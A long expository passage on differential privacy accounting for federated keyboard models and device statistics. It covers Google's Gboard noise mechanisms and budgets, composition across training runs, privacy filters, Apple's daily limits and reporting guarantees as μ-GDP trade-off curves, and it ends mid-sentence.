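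The Brazilian training run was almost seven times as long as the Portuguese one, but its ρ was only about a quarter as large because Brazil has far more phones. With the same software and noise, users in a small language community get a weaker privacy guarantee. For Portugal, ρ = 1.86 corresponds to ε = 13.69 at δ = 10^(−10).

All of these figures assume that phones follow their timers. If a phone did not, only its own guarantee would be weaker.

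### Matrix factorisation

The server can also correlate noise in a simpler way than tree aggregation. In each round, it adds fresh noise to the sum of the updates and subtracts half of the previous round's noise, so half of each round's noise cancels one round later. After 2,000 rounds, the running sum contains about 22 times the noise of a single round, instead of about 45 times without the subtraction.

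The cancellation also helps an observer, because noise from round 1 reappears in round 2 and comparing the two results reveals something about that noise. The privacy loss can be calculated by assuming that the observer undoes the subtraction completely. This leaves independent noise in every round but spreads the effect of a single contribution over several rounds, with sizes 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The squares of these sizes add up to 4/3, so ρ is a third higher than with independent noise. If the server adds about 15% more noise to compensate, the running sum still has only 58% of the noise that independent draws would give.

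In this example, if the server uses the same phone in two consecutive rounds, the effects overlap and ρ is 50% higher than for two uses far apart. With a gap of ten rounds, ρ is only 0.1% higher.

Matrix factorisation generalises this idea. A matrix C describes how each contribution's effect extends over later rounds once the observer has undone the cancellation. If the vector u has a 1 for every round that uses the phone and a 0 for every other round, and if clipping limits each update to length 1, then

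ρ = ‖Cu‖²/(2σ²),

for the permitted pattern u that makes this largest. Designers look for the C that leaves the least noise in the running sums at a given ρ. The name comes from the way they split the matrix that computes the running sums into a product of two matrices, one of which is C.

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) compares several choices of C. With one type, the banded matrix, a contribution stops having any effect after a set number of rounds. It gives very good results, but the operator has to estimate minSep before training, and the server has to store hundreds of noise vectors, each as large as the model. McMahan and colleagues instead used a matrix whose effects fade gradually, which needs only four stored vectors. For matrices like this, the worst case is a phone that takes part as early as possible and then returns as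 soon as minSep allows.

On an Indonesian model, replacing tree aggregation with the new matrix reduced ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 and ε from 9.29 to 3.93, while next-word accuracy stayed about the same (5.80% and 5.87%). Both runs lasted 2,350 rounds, and each device took part at most five times (maxP), at least 437 rounds apart with the tree and 447 with the new matrix (minSep). The new matrix changes the noise itself, unlike a change of accounting software, so the model reveals less in the worst case.

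Using some phones more often can still reduce the total privacy loss, ε, if more noise is added. In one Brazilian run with 6,500 phones per round, no phone took part more than once, and ε was 1.25. McMahan and colleagues then increased the number of phones per round to 12,000 and raised the noise multiplier in proportion, from 8.7 to 16.1. Some phones had to take part twice, but ε fell to 0.98 because the extra noise lowered it by more than the second use raised it. Accuracy hardly changed because the noise was spread over more phones.

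*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists ten languages and regional variants for which Gboard used DP-FTRL by February 2023. By May 2025, according to McMahan and colleagues, Google had replaced every federated language model in Gboard with one that has a differential privacy guarantee. Among the models they describe, the guarantees varied widely in strength, from ε = 1.23 for Brazilian Portuguese to ε = 11.58 for Mexican Spanish.

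### Collecting the data before training

Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, collects encrypted data from phones before training begins. The training program can then use any upload in any round, even if the phone is no longer available, so it can use all uploads equally often and space the uses of each one as far apart as possible.

The change also affects whose data goes into the model. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model, using 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices for each. The earlier system trained for 38 days, during which 35.5 million devices were available at some point. Of these, only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed, while 20.5 million never received a training task and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. In the new system, 17.8 million devices uploaded data in about six days, and training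 used all of it.

More people therefore have some privacy loss under the new system, but each of them can have less. The earlier run used data from 8.5 million devices 19.5 million times, an average of 2.3 uses per device, and devices that were often available could have been used more. The new run spread the same number of uses over 17.8 million uploads, or 1.1 per device. The 27 million devices that the earlier run left out had no privacy loss from it.

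For an English model, Daly and colleagues report how the new schedule changed the privacy calculation at 5,000 rounds:

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| maxP | 8 | 3 |
| minSep | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The participation limit is 3 because some uploads must be used three times. With 6,500 devices in each of 5,000 rounds, the run makes 32.5 million uses of 11.8 million uploads, an average of 2.75 each. One pass through all the uploads takes a little over 1,800 rounds, which is the minimum gap between uses of the same upload.

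At equal noise, the new schedule gives a ρ about 3.4 times lower than the earlier one, since ρ depends on the square of the noise multiplier and (9.54/5.16)² is about 3.4. Lowering maxP from 8 to 3 would alone account for a factor of about 2.7. The rest comes from the wider gap and a matrix C that suits it.

A device can't take part 2.75 times, so the guarantee has to allow for three uses, even though about a quarter of the uploads are used only twice. Daly and colleagues point out that the noise requirement jumps whenever maxP goes up by one, so they recommend stopping just before that happens. The Japanese run went slightly past that point. Its 17.8 million uploads were enough for about 2,740 rounds with one use each, and the last 260 or so rounds raised maxP from 1 to 2.

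Waiting for more uploads would also lower maxP, but the decryption keys expire after a set period, so each extra day of collection leaves one day less for training. With a 30-day expiry, a program that has collected data for ten days has 20 days left for training.

### Why the new system does not yet benefit from random sampling

Since the program can now use any upload in any round, it could in principle select uploads at random, which would reduce the privacy loss. Daly and colleagues do not claim this reduction, because Google can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. They suggest hiding the selection by either shuffling the data verifiably or fetching more uploads than a round needs and keeping secret which ones it uses.

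Even then, the usual sampling formulas would not apply, because they assume independent noise in each round. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) presents a method for correlated noise. In each round, the program selects every item independently with some probability, except for items that it used in the previous b − 1 rounds. To calculate the privacy loss, Dong and Ganesh simulate many possible outcomes of the run and estimate δ from the average.

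An older method divides the data into groups and draws from one group per round. To use each item in 1% of rounds with a gap of eight rounds, it must select each item in the current group with 8% probability. Dong and Ganesh's method needs a probability of about 1.1%, because it excludes only the items used in a recent round. The smaller probability gives stronger protection when the noise is low to moderate, but the two methods give practically the same guarantee when the noise is very high.

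Google's schedule would leave little room for this kind of random selection. If each device has to wait until all the others have uploaded before it uploads again, only the initial order can be random. An operator who wanted more randomness would have to accept a shorter minimum gap between a device's uploads.

### A threefold reduction in ρ

Daly and colleagues also tested an English model from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. They had adjusted the older figure to the same noise mechanism, so the difference does not include gains from a better choice of C. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

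Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller, which is correct for ρ. The reduction in ε is smaller. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proved the conversion from the previous section, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). At δ = 10^(−10), it gives

- for ρ = 0.641, an ε of about 8.3;
- for ρ = 0.215, an ε of about 4.7.

At these levels, ε depends mostly on the square root of ρ, so dividing ρ by three divides ε by only about 1.8. Numerical accounting gives somewhat lower values than the formula. For ρ = 0.61, for instance, Xu and colleagues report an ε of 7.31, while the formula gives 8.1.

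The improvement is still substantial. Leaving δ aside, one person's data can make an outcome up to about 4,100 times as likely at an ε of 8.3, and up to about 110 times as likely at an ε of 4.7. But even at 4.7, the observer who starts at 50% could end up about 99% sure.

### One person with several devices

Since Google's figures apply per device, the guarantee is weaker for someone who types on both a phone and a tablet.

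Bun and Steinke proved that if a procedure has a guarantee of ρ for one contributor, its guarantee for a group of k contributors is k²ρ. The square appears because two devices can shift the result twice as far as one, and ρ grows with the square of the shift. For Gaussian noise, no better general bound is possible. Two devices in the English run therefore have a joint ρ of up to

2² × 0.215 = 0.86,

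which corresponds to an ε of about 9.8. This is weaker than the 0.641 that the older model guaranteed for a single device. With three devices, ρ could reach 1.94, and ε about 15.3.

The worst case, a loss of 0.86, requires the run to use both devices in the same rounds and their updates to point in the same direction. Updates in the same direction are plausible for someone who types the same names and phrases on both devices. Use in the same rounds is less likely, but the minimum gap does not prevent it, because the gap applies to each device separately. If the run uses the two devices far apart, their losses add up to about 0.43. A given person's actual loss may be between these two figures or lower, but a guarantee that has to hold for everyone with two devices must use 0.86.

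Replacing a phone can have a similar effect. The earlier system kept its timer on the phone, so a new phone could take part even if the old one had done so the day before.

Google could double the noise to give people with two devices the guarantee it now states for one, though the model would lose some accuracy. It could instead link each person's devices, for example through their accounts, and apply maxP and minSep to all of them together. That would avoid the extra noise, but the system would have to handle more identifying information than it does now.

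### Several people with one device

When a family shares a tablet, the device-level guarantee covers everything anyone types on it. Adding or removing all of the tablet's data can change the result only within the stated limit, so each family member has at least that much protection. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee for shared devices as stronger than a user-level one. If a family member also has their own phone, the guarantee covers their data on each device separately.

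The guarantee is weaker for information that appears on many devices. If five relatives type the same home address on their phones, removing one phone's data still leaves the address in the training data. Hiding whether the address was in the data at all requires hiding the contributions of all five phones together, and ρ for the group can be as high as 25 × 0.215, or about 5.4.

Dong and Ganesh consider data that belongs to several users. They define the guarantee by removing every item linked to a given user, including items shared with others. Their method first limits the number of items per user. Whenever it draws an item, it blocks all items that share a user with it for the next b − 1 rounds. In a test case where every pair of users shares one item, the older method of dividing the data into b groups would have to discard all but about 1/b of the items, while theirs can keep them.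 Applying this to a keyboard would require a record of which people each piece of text belongs to, which phones do not have for ordinary typing.

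## Keeping a total across models and years

The ρ of 0.215 that Google states for its English keyboard model covers one device in one training run. Google has trained more than one model for the same language, as it did for Spanish in 2022 and 2023, and a phone can contribute to each. Daly and colleagues give no total across models. To find out how much privacy a phone's owner may have lost overall, one has to know what period a stated budget covers and which computations it includes.

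A budget can cover one run, all runs behind one model, all models that use a person's data, or everything an operator computes from that data over the person's lifetime. The table shows how much this choice matters for a device that takes part in every run, assuming each run has a ρ of 0.215. The numbers of runs are made up.

| What the total includes | Runs | ρ | ε at δ = 10^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
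| One training run | 1 | 0.215 | 4.7 |
| One released model and two trial runs | 3 | 0.645 | 8.4 |
| Four released models | 4 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Four released models with two trial runs each | 12 | 2.58 | 18.0 |
| Four released models a year for ten years | 40 | 8.6 | 36.7 |

An operator could truthfully publish the 4.7 in each of these cases, as long as it said the figure was for a single run.

### Four successive models

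For four models, the rhos add up to 4 × 0.215 = 0.86, or an ε of about 9.8 at δ = 10^(−10).

Someone who knew only the four epsilons would have to add those instead, which gives about 18.7. The deltas also add up, to 4 × 10^(−10). At that δ, the calculation with ρ gives an ε of about 9.5. An operator that publishes ρ for each model therefore lets outsiders calculate a much tighter total than one that publishes only ε.

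The increase from 4.7 to 9.8 matters most for an observer who starts out doubtful. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Google used a certain phone's data. Ignoring δ, one model could raise this to at most about 10%, and four models to at most about 95%.

The total of 0.86 compares a phone that contributed to all four models with one that contributed to none. The phone's contribution to any single run still has a guarantee of 0.215, even if later runs start from that run's model. But a name the owner typed all year can influence all four models, so only the total covers it.

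### Failed runs and trial runs

A run adds to the total as soon as anyone outside the trusted part of the system sees a result from it, even if the operator then discards the model. A run that crashes before any result gets out adds nothing to it.

A crash partway through training is harder to deal with. Daly and colleagues describe a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its state in encrypted form after every round. If it fails during round 206, their system lets it restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise, and anyone could average the two versions to cancel some of that noise. With this restriction, a restart needs no extra privacy budget.

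Trial runs are a bigger problem. Developers usually choose settings such as the step size by training several models and comparing them (a hyperparameter search). If they try ten settings on the same devices at ρ = 0.215 each and look at all ten models, the total ρ is 2.15, or an ε of about 16.2.

Releasing only the best of the ten doesn't reduce the figure to 0.215, because the developers compared all ten to choose it, and Alice's data may have determined their choice. Someone who sees only the released one may learn much less than a figure of 2.15 allows, but the operator needs a proof before it can state a lower figure.

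Developers can avoid most of this privacy loss by choosing the settings on public text, or by running each trial on a separate group of phones so that no phone takes part in more than one. But testing the candidate settings on users' phones is also a computation on their data, and it belongs in the total if the results leave the phones.

Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration for each model in their experiments. They suggest that the program inside the trusted hardware could try several settings and stop the poor ones early. Their sample policy includes a program that stops if the ρ it computes exceeds 0.58. A check like this could cover a whole search if the program counted the privacy loss from every candidate, but it would not count the loss from other programs that use data from the same phone.

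### When the total depends on earlier results

Operators rarely plan ten years of training in advance. Whether they train another model, and how much noise they add, may depend on how well the last one worked. Ordinary composition theorems let an operator choose each computation in the light of earlier results, but they assume a fixed number of computations with a fixed privacy loss for each. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, drew attention to this assumption and defined two tools for cases where it fails:

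- A privacy filter stops the computation before it exceeds a total fixed in advance.
- A privacy odometer gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, with no total fixed in advance.

Rogers and colleagues prove that one can apply the usual formula at the end, to whatever happened, for basic composition, where the epsilons add, but not for advanced composition.

Advanced composition relies on positive and negative losses cancelling. After a fixed number of rounds T, the total loss is unlikely to exceed its average by more than some multiple of √T. An analyst might know everyone's data but not whether the system used Alice's. After each round, this analyst can calculate how strongly the results so far suggest that it did, and can stop when the evidence happens to be unusually strong.

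This freedom weakens a filter's guarantee only slightly. If the loss drifts up and down at random, the chance that it crosses a fixed line at some point is only about twice the chance that it ends above it. An odometer is harder to build because its bound has to hold after every round. A bound that grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds isn't enough, since a random walk that continues for long enough will cross any such bound.

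Rogers and colleagues found a filter that matches advanced composition up to a constant factor. Their odometer is worse by a factor of at most √(log log n), where n is the size of the dataset. This factor is about 2 for ten million people, and they prove that in some cases no odometer can avoid it. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) improved both tools. Its filters match advanced composition including the constants. Its odometers can also match it at one moment chosen in advance, or at all moments with a similarly small gap.

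#### Adding rhos under a fixed limit

For ρ, the filter is simple. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, prove that an operator can add up the rhos as it goes along and stop before the sum exceeds the limit. Their proof works with the Rényi cost at a given order α:

1. Take the probability of the results so far with Alice's data, divide it by their probability without her data, and raise this ratio to the power α.
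2. Each new computation multiplies the result by another factor. Averaged over what would happen without her data, this factor is at most e^((α−1)R), where R is the Rényi cost of the computation that the operator has just chosen.
3. Divide by e^((α−1)R) after each computation. The resulting quantity starts at 1 and cannot rise on average, whatever the operator chooses next.
4. This still holds if the operator stops at a moment that depends on the results. If the costs never add up to more than B, the average in step 1 is therefore at most e^((α−1)B), which means that the whole process has a Rényi cost of at most B.

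The same argument works in the other direction and at every order, so the rhos can simply be added.

Suppose an operator sets a limit of 0.86 for each device. It uses 0.215 on the first model, dislikes the result and uses 0.4 on the second. That leaves 0.245 for all later models that use the same device. The filter permits this even though the operator chose the second amount after seeing the first result. The theorem does not provide a running total for an operator that has never set a limit. Such an operator needs an odometer, unless it fixed the schedule and the noise beforehand.

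#### Why exact accounting can fail

Numerical accountants give the lowest totals for a fixed plan, so it would be natural to use one as a filter. Two groups proved independently in 2026 that this can break the guarantee. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, give an example in which every step uses a random half of the data. After the first step, the analyst can continue in one of two ways:

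- two steps with moderate noise (half the size of one person's largest possible effect);
- one step with so much noise that it reveals almost nothing, and one with very little noise (a tenth of that effect).

The low-noise step exposes a person almost completely if the sample includes them, and reveals almost nothing about them otherwise. The moderate steps give weaker evidence more often. Neither option is worse in every respect, so an analyst who has seen the first result can pick the one that will help more. Each option meets the budget if the analyst commits to it in advance, but choosing between them after seeing the result can exceed it.

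*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact filter is valid for every budget only if, for any two permitted sequences of computations, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Plain Gaussian noise meets this condition because less noise is always more revealing, but random sampling generally doesn't. The paper also proves that when the condition isn't met, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds and with 1/ε and 1/δ. That factor may still be too large for an operator to ignore. For a series of models with no fixed plan, adding rhos is safer, though it gives a somewhat higher total.

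### A separate total for each person

The totals so far are calculated as if every device's update had the maximum length in every round. Many updates are shorter, and because ρ grows with the square of an update's effect, an update a third of the maximum length adds only a ninth as much to the total.

Feldman and Zrnic keep a separate total of each person's actual privacy loss. Before each computation, their filter excludes the data of anyone whose total would exceed the limit and uses everyone else's. The limit guaranteed to each person is the same, but keeping separate totals lets the operator use most people's data for longer.

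They apply this to a platform that counts how many users take part in various activities and chooses the next activity to count after seeing earlier results. A user who doesn't take part in an activity loses no privacy from that count. If the platform stops counting a person after ten activities and sets a limit of ρ = 0.86, it can publish any number of counts, and at least 95% of them will be within about six of the true number among people it still counts. However, if many users have already taken part in ten activities, later counts will miss them.

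Training with correlated noise would need a modified version of this method, because each contribution affects several later rounds.

Personal totals are risky to publish. Feldman and Zrnic point out that a person's total depends on their sensitive data, so it is not a formal guarantee by itself. If the platform counts the members of a diabetes support group and Alice's total goes up that day, anyone who can see her total learns that she is a member. The list of people the filter has excluded can reveal information in the same way. An operator can safely publish the common limit, but it has to protect the individual totals as carefully as the data.

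### Apple's daily budget

An operator can limit the total privacy loss per day rather than over a person's lifetime, resetting the count each day. Apple did this when it introduced differential privacy in 2016. Its system collects usage statistics instead of training a shared model, and each device adds noise to its own records, but the losses add up in the same way.

Apple did not publish its parameters at first. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by decompiling the software, reading its configuration files and observing what it sent. For the four uses that Apple had announced, they found these limits:

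| Data | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Links into apps did not seem to work on the Mac yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, where the limit for new words was lower, the maximum was 14 a day.

The system added new budget every day, and unused budget carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then have 20 emoji records sent over two days. Tang and colleagues found no limit on the total over a device's lifetime. At an epsilon of 16 a day, the total reaches 5,840 in a year. More careful accounting with the zCDP formula still gives about 4,200.

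Apple also changed the limits without notice. It doubled the daily limit on new-word records between two versions of macOS, and a test version of iOS 11 allowed at least 29 more ε per day than before. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its rate of privacy loss and let users adjust it.

*How One of Apple’s Key Privacy Safeguards Falls Short*, a Wired article reposted by Unwanted Witness, reports that Apple replied that the collection is opt-in and disputed many of the findings, including how far it could link data to a particular user. In a later explanation, summarised in MacSurfer's *Apple to iPhone, Mac users*, Apple says the records arrive at a server with restricted access, which drops the IP addresses. Apple says it then can't tell whether an emoji record and a record of a visited website come from the same person.

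This is a reasonable objection to treating 5,840 as a measure of what Apple learns about someone. An observer who can't tell which records come from the same user can't combine them as the sum assumes. But Apple adds noise on the device so that users don't have to trust its servers, and here they still have to trust a server to delete the information that links the records. Users did opt in, but in 2017 they could not find out from Apple what total they were agreeing to.

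Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, written for iOS 11, allows an ε of 4 per contribution for word suggestions, search hints, emoji and two kinds of Safari data, and an ε of 2 for the types of health data that people edit. The limit is one contribution a day for emoji and health, and two for each of the others. If these limits apply to each feature separately, someone who uses all of them can reach a total ε of 38 a day. Apple does not state this sum or any total over time. It keeps the records for up to 18 months, which limits what a later intruder could find but does not undo what Apple has already learned from them.

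The ε of 4 is also uncertain. A 2022 copy of the overview says that each entry of an encoded record flips with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), while a version that Apple's website still listed in 2026 has ε/2 in place of ε. Changing one emoji to another changes two entries, so the loss is 2ε under the older formula and ε under the newer one. The older formula may be a misprint, but if the software used it, the loss per emoji would be 8.

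### Budgets attached to blocks of data

A block budget covers a batch of data instead of a person or a day. The operator divides incoming data into blocks, for example by quarter, and gives each block a fixed budget. Every model that uses a block uses up part of that block's budget, and when nothing is left, the operator stops using the block. Each new block of data gets its own budget, so training can continue indefinitely. Sage, a research platform for machine learning, took this approach in 2019.

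Suppose each quarter's data has a privacy budget of ρ = 0.86, and an operator uses it to train four models at 0.215 each. The total privacy loss from the data a phone contributed that quarter then has a permanent limit of 0.86, or an ε of 9.8. This is a stronger guarantee than a budget that renews daily and lets the operator use the same data again every day.

For the phone's owner, the total still grows. If the phone contributes every quarter for ten years, it appears in 40 blocks and its total reaches 34.4, or an ε of about 91. Which figure matters depends on what the owner wants to hide. The ε of 9.8 covers a trip that the owner wrote about in a single quarter, but not the owner's home address, which may appear in all 40 blocks.

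The expiring decryption keys in Google's newest keyboard system have a similar effect, although Daly and colleagues say the system enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis. A later model needs new uploads, which may contain the same names and addresses as the old ones.

### A limit for each training run

A limit on each training run gives the least protection over time, because the budget resets whenever the operator starts another run. Google chose this approach for On-Device Personalization, a system that was meant to let app developers train models on data from Android phones. It was designed to provide user-level differential privacy in each run, with no limit across runs.

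The design does not match its own assumptions about attackers. It assumes that developers and other users may work together, that they have unlimited computing power, and that they can see everything that leaves the phones and the trusted hardware. Such attackers could collect the models from every run and every app. A limit on each run bounds what they can learn from one model but sets no fixed bound on what they can learn from all of them.

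In October 2025, Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced that Google would retire the system along with several other technologies, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. On its reference page, *android.adservices.ondevicepersonalization*, Google now tells developers to stop building on the system, says that future Android releases will not support it, and offers no direct replacement. Chavez did not say when it would stop working on existing phones.

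### Should a budget renew?

The main argument for renewal is that a useful service has no end date, while any fixed budget runs out. Francis reports in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theoreticians generally regard an ε below 1 as probably acceptable. If a keyboard maker trained four models a year and wanted to stay within ε = 1 for ten years, each model could have a ρ of only about 0.00027. Each would need about 28 times as much noise as Google's English model, which has a ρ of 0.215. Even keeping the ten-year total ρ at 0.215 would require more than six times as much noise in each model as Google used.

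The operator could instead use each phone until its budget ran out and then exclude it permanently. Over time, the model would learn mostly from people who had recently bought a phone or started using the keyboard, and it would work less well for long-standing users.

Supporters of renewal can also argue that a lifetime total exaggerates the harm, because much of what people type, such as dinner plans, soon becomes less sensitive. Knowing which emoji someone used today is also little help in guessing which one they used a year ago. If the data is new each time, a limit per period protects each piece of it.

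The argument against renewal is that some facts hardly change. People keep their names, their native languages and many illnesses for life, and they may keep an address for decades. Each new period gives an observer another noisy measurement of the same fact.

The coin-flip survey about drug use shows how quickly privacy loss adds up. One answer has an ε of about 1.1 and leaves real doubt. Suppose a phone asks the same question every day for 30 days and flips new coins each time. A user will answer yes on about 22 days, and a non-user on about 8. Someone who sees all the answers and guesses based on the majority will be right more than 99% of the time, although no single answer exceeded its daily budget.

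The Mac Observer's *Google’s Differential Privacy May be Better Than Apple’s* gives a more extreme example, in which an ε of 14 per day means analysts could be 50% sure that a person has a certain medical condition after one upload and practically certain after two. These figures are about right for a condition that affects one person in a million, since e^14 is about 1.2 million.

For a fact that stays the same, the phone can randomize its answer once and repeat that noisy answer every day, so the observer learns nothing new after the first day. Google's RAPPOR, an earlier system for collecting statistics, reuses noisy answers in this way. According to The Mac Observer, it had an ε of 2 for a given piece of data and an upper limit of 8 to 9 over a user's lifetime. This method doesn't work for federated training, because a phone's update depends on the current model and on everything else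 its owner has typed, so the phone has no fixed answer to repeat.

Renewal is therefore easiest to defend for data that changes, but only some keyboard text does. The same week of typing can include a passing remark and the name of a chronic illness, and the system can't reliably tell them apart. An operator that renews its budget can still keep a second total for each device, with a limit high enough to last for years. At ρ = 0.215 per model and four models a year, a limit of 8.6 would last ten years. That limit corresponds to an ε of 36.7, which would guarantee practically nothing, but the operator would at least have to decide in advance how much privacy loss to allow. It could lower the figure by adding more noise or using each phone for fewer models.

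## Stating the guarantee without misleading

Operators usually publish a guarantee as one pair of numbers, an ε at a chosen δ. Readers then compare the epsilons, which works only if the deltas are the same. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two systems that add Gaussian noise, in which the one with ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−9) protects people better than the one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^(−5).

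Any system with Gaussian noise satisfies a whole series of guarantees at once, and its ε rises as δ gets smaller. Calculating both systems at both deltas makes them comparable:

| | ε at δ = 10^(−5) | ε at δ = 10^(−9) |
|---|---|---|
| System published as ε = 6 | 6 | 8.3 |
| System published as ε = 8 | 5.7 | 8 |

The system published as ε = 8 adds about 4% more noise, relative to the largest effect one person can have, so its ε is lower at every δ.

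An operator could truthfully publish several different values of ε for the same model. Google's English keyboard model has ρ = 0.215, which the zCDP formula converts to the earlier figure of ε = 4.7 at δ = 10^(−10). An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 4.1 at the same δ, and about 2.7 at δ = 10^(−5), a common choice in research papers.

### Trade-off curves

Gomez and colleagues prefer to describe a guarantee by the mistakes an attacker can't avoid. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's data, sees the models and has to say whether the training used Alice's data. Wrongly saying yes is a false positive, and wrongly saying no is a false negative. An attacker who says yes more readily makes fewer false negatives but more false positives.

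The trade-off curve f(α) gives the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can achieve at a false positive rate of α. An attacker who guesses at random has a false negative rate of 1 − α, so a curve close to that line means strong privacy. A system whose curve is never below another's is at least as private in every respect.

A single (ε, δ) pair also implies a trade-off curve, but usually a very pessimistic one, because the curve must hold for every system that satisfies the pair, including systems that protect privacy much less well than the one in question.

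Gaussian differential privacy, or GDP, uses a curve with one parameter, μ (mu). Imagine two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are μ apart. Somebody draws one number from one of them, and the attacker has to say which. A system satisfies μ-GDP if finding out whether it used Alice's data is at least as hard as this. The trade-off curve is

f(α) = Φ(Φ^(−1)(1 − α) − μ),

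where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 is below x. At μ = 0 the two curves coincide and the attacker can only guess.

For plain Gaussian noise, μ is the largest effect one contributor can have, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Since ρ is half the square of that ratio,

μ = √(2ρ).

The formula also holds for Google's keyboard models, whose noise is Gaussian and whose ρ includes no reduction for random sampling.

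### Why 63% and 99% are both correct

For the English keyboard model, μ = √(2 × 0.215), or about 0.66. Suppose it is equally likely that the run did or did not use a certain phone's data. The best attacker puts a cutoff halfway between the two bell curves and says yes whenever the number is above it. This is correct with probability

Φ(μ/2) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 63%.

At ε = 4.7, an observer who starts out 50% sure that particular data was used in training can end up about 99% sure.

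The 63% is an average over everything that could happen in training. The 99% is a limit on the observer's belief after the most revealing results, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. Such results are extremely rare with Gaussian noise. If the run did use the phone's data, the chances of the observer becoming this sure are at most:

| Observer's final belief | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 55% | About 1 in 2 |
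| Above 75% | About 1 in 11 |
| Above 90% | About 1 in 800 |
| Above 95% | About 1 in 63,000 |
| Above 99% | About 1 in 80 billion |

The 63% figure describes how often an attacker would be right over many attempts. The lower rows of the table are more useful to someone who worries about being the unlucky exception, and they matter when a run has many contributors. With ten million phones, an attacker who knew everyone else's data when targeting each owner could, on average, become more than 95% sure about roughly 160 owners.

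The published ε alone would not rule out a much worse system. Suppose a phone answers one yes-or-no question about its owner and tells the truth 99% of the time. Its ε is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6, slightly better than the keyboard model's 4.7. But an attacker who takes the phone's answer as true will be right 99% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. The smallest μ that covers this scheme is about 4.7, compared with 0.66 for the keyboard model, so publishing μ would show the difference.

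The trade-off curve also limits attacks that try to guess a secret. According to Gomez and colleagues, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly with the model is at most the chance of detecting a contributor when the false positive rate equals the attacker's chance without the model. With μ = 0.66, an attacker who had a 1% chance of guessing a secret without the model could raise it to at most 4.7%.

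### How well μ fits

Gomez and colleagues propose that operators compute the exact trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and then publish the smallest μ whose curve is nowhere above it. This μ never overstates the protection. They also recommend using a measure called *regret* to check how much it understates the protection.

To find the regret, take the true curve and reduce both of the attacker's error rates by the same amount, κ. The regret is the smallest κ that brings the true curve down to or below the published one everywhere:

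f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) for every α,

where f is the true curve and g the one that follows from the published figures. If the regret is below 1%, μ overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage (the rate of correct yeses minus the rate of false ones) by no more than two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues regard this as accurate enough to leave out the rest of the curve.

*Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* compares μ with the (ε, δ) pair for an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps, each using a random third of the examples. The classifier's μ was 1.57, which means that an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% could recognise at most 61% of the training examples. From the published pair alone, ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−5), a reader could not rule out an attacker who recognises more than 99.9% at the same false positive rate. The paper puts the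 regret, a measure of how much a summary overstates the privacy risk, at 0.1% for μ and 21% for the pair.

Publishing only ρ was no better, with a regret of 21.8%, because a reader who doesn't know the type of noise has to assume the worst type. Google could fix this for its keyboard models just by stating that the noise is Gaussian and that ρ includes no reduction for sampling, which would let anyone calculate μ from ρ.

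μ fits some systems less well. For ordinary training with random sampling, Gomez and colleagues found a regret below 1% whenever the noise multiplier was at least 2 and training ran for at least 400 steps. Shorter or less noisy runs need a separate check. For randomised response, the technique behind the coin-flip survey, they report a regret of 5.8%, and μ greatly exaggerates what a cautious attacker could do. If a system is known only by one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, there may be no valid μ, because the system might publish somebody's data in full with probability δ. In such cases they advise publishing the curve itself, or the tightest guarantee available, along with ε.

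Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, prefers to keep (ε, δ) as the common format, and would have operators use the more precise measures internally and convert the result at the end. Cyffers argues that a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of ε matters, and that no single number can rank all systems correctly.

Converting μ into ε can also produce an invalid guarantee. Cyffers gives the formula ε = μ√(2 ln(1/δ)), which leaves out a term of μ²/2. For one keyboard model, the missing term is only 0.2. For forty such models, μ is 4.1 and the formula gives an ε of 28, which is too low to be valid at δ = 10^(−10). With the missing term, ε is 36.7. An operator can let readers catch errors of this kind by publishing one more number, ρ or μ, next to ε.

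### How large epsilon may be

Researchers have not agreed on a maximum for ε. *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide written mainly by Google researchers, suggests three tiers for machine-learning models:

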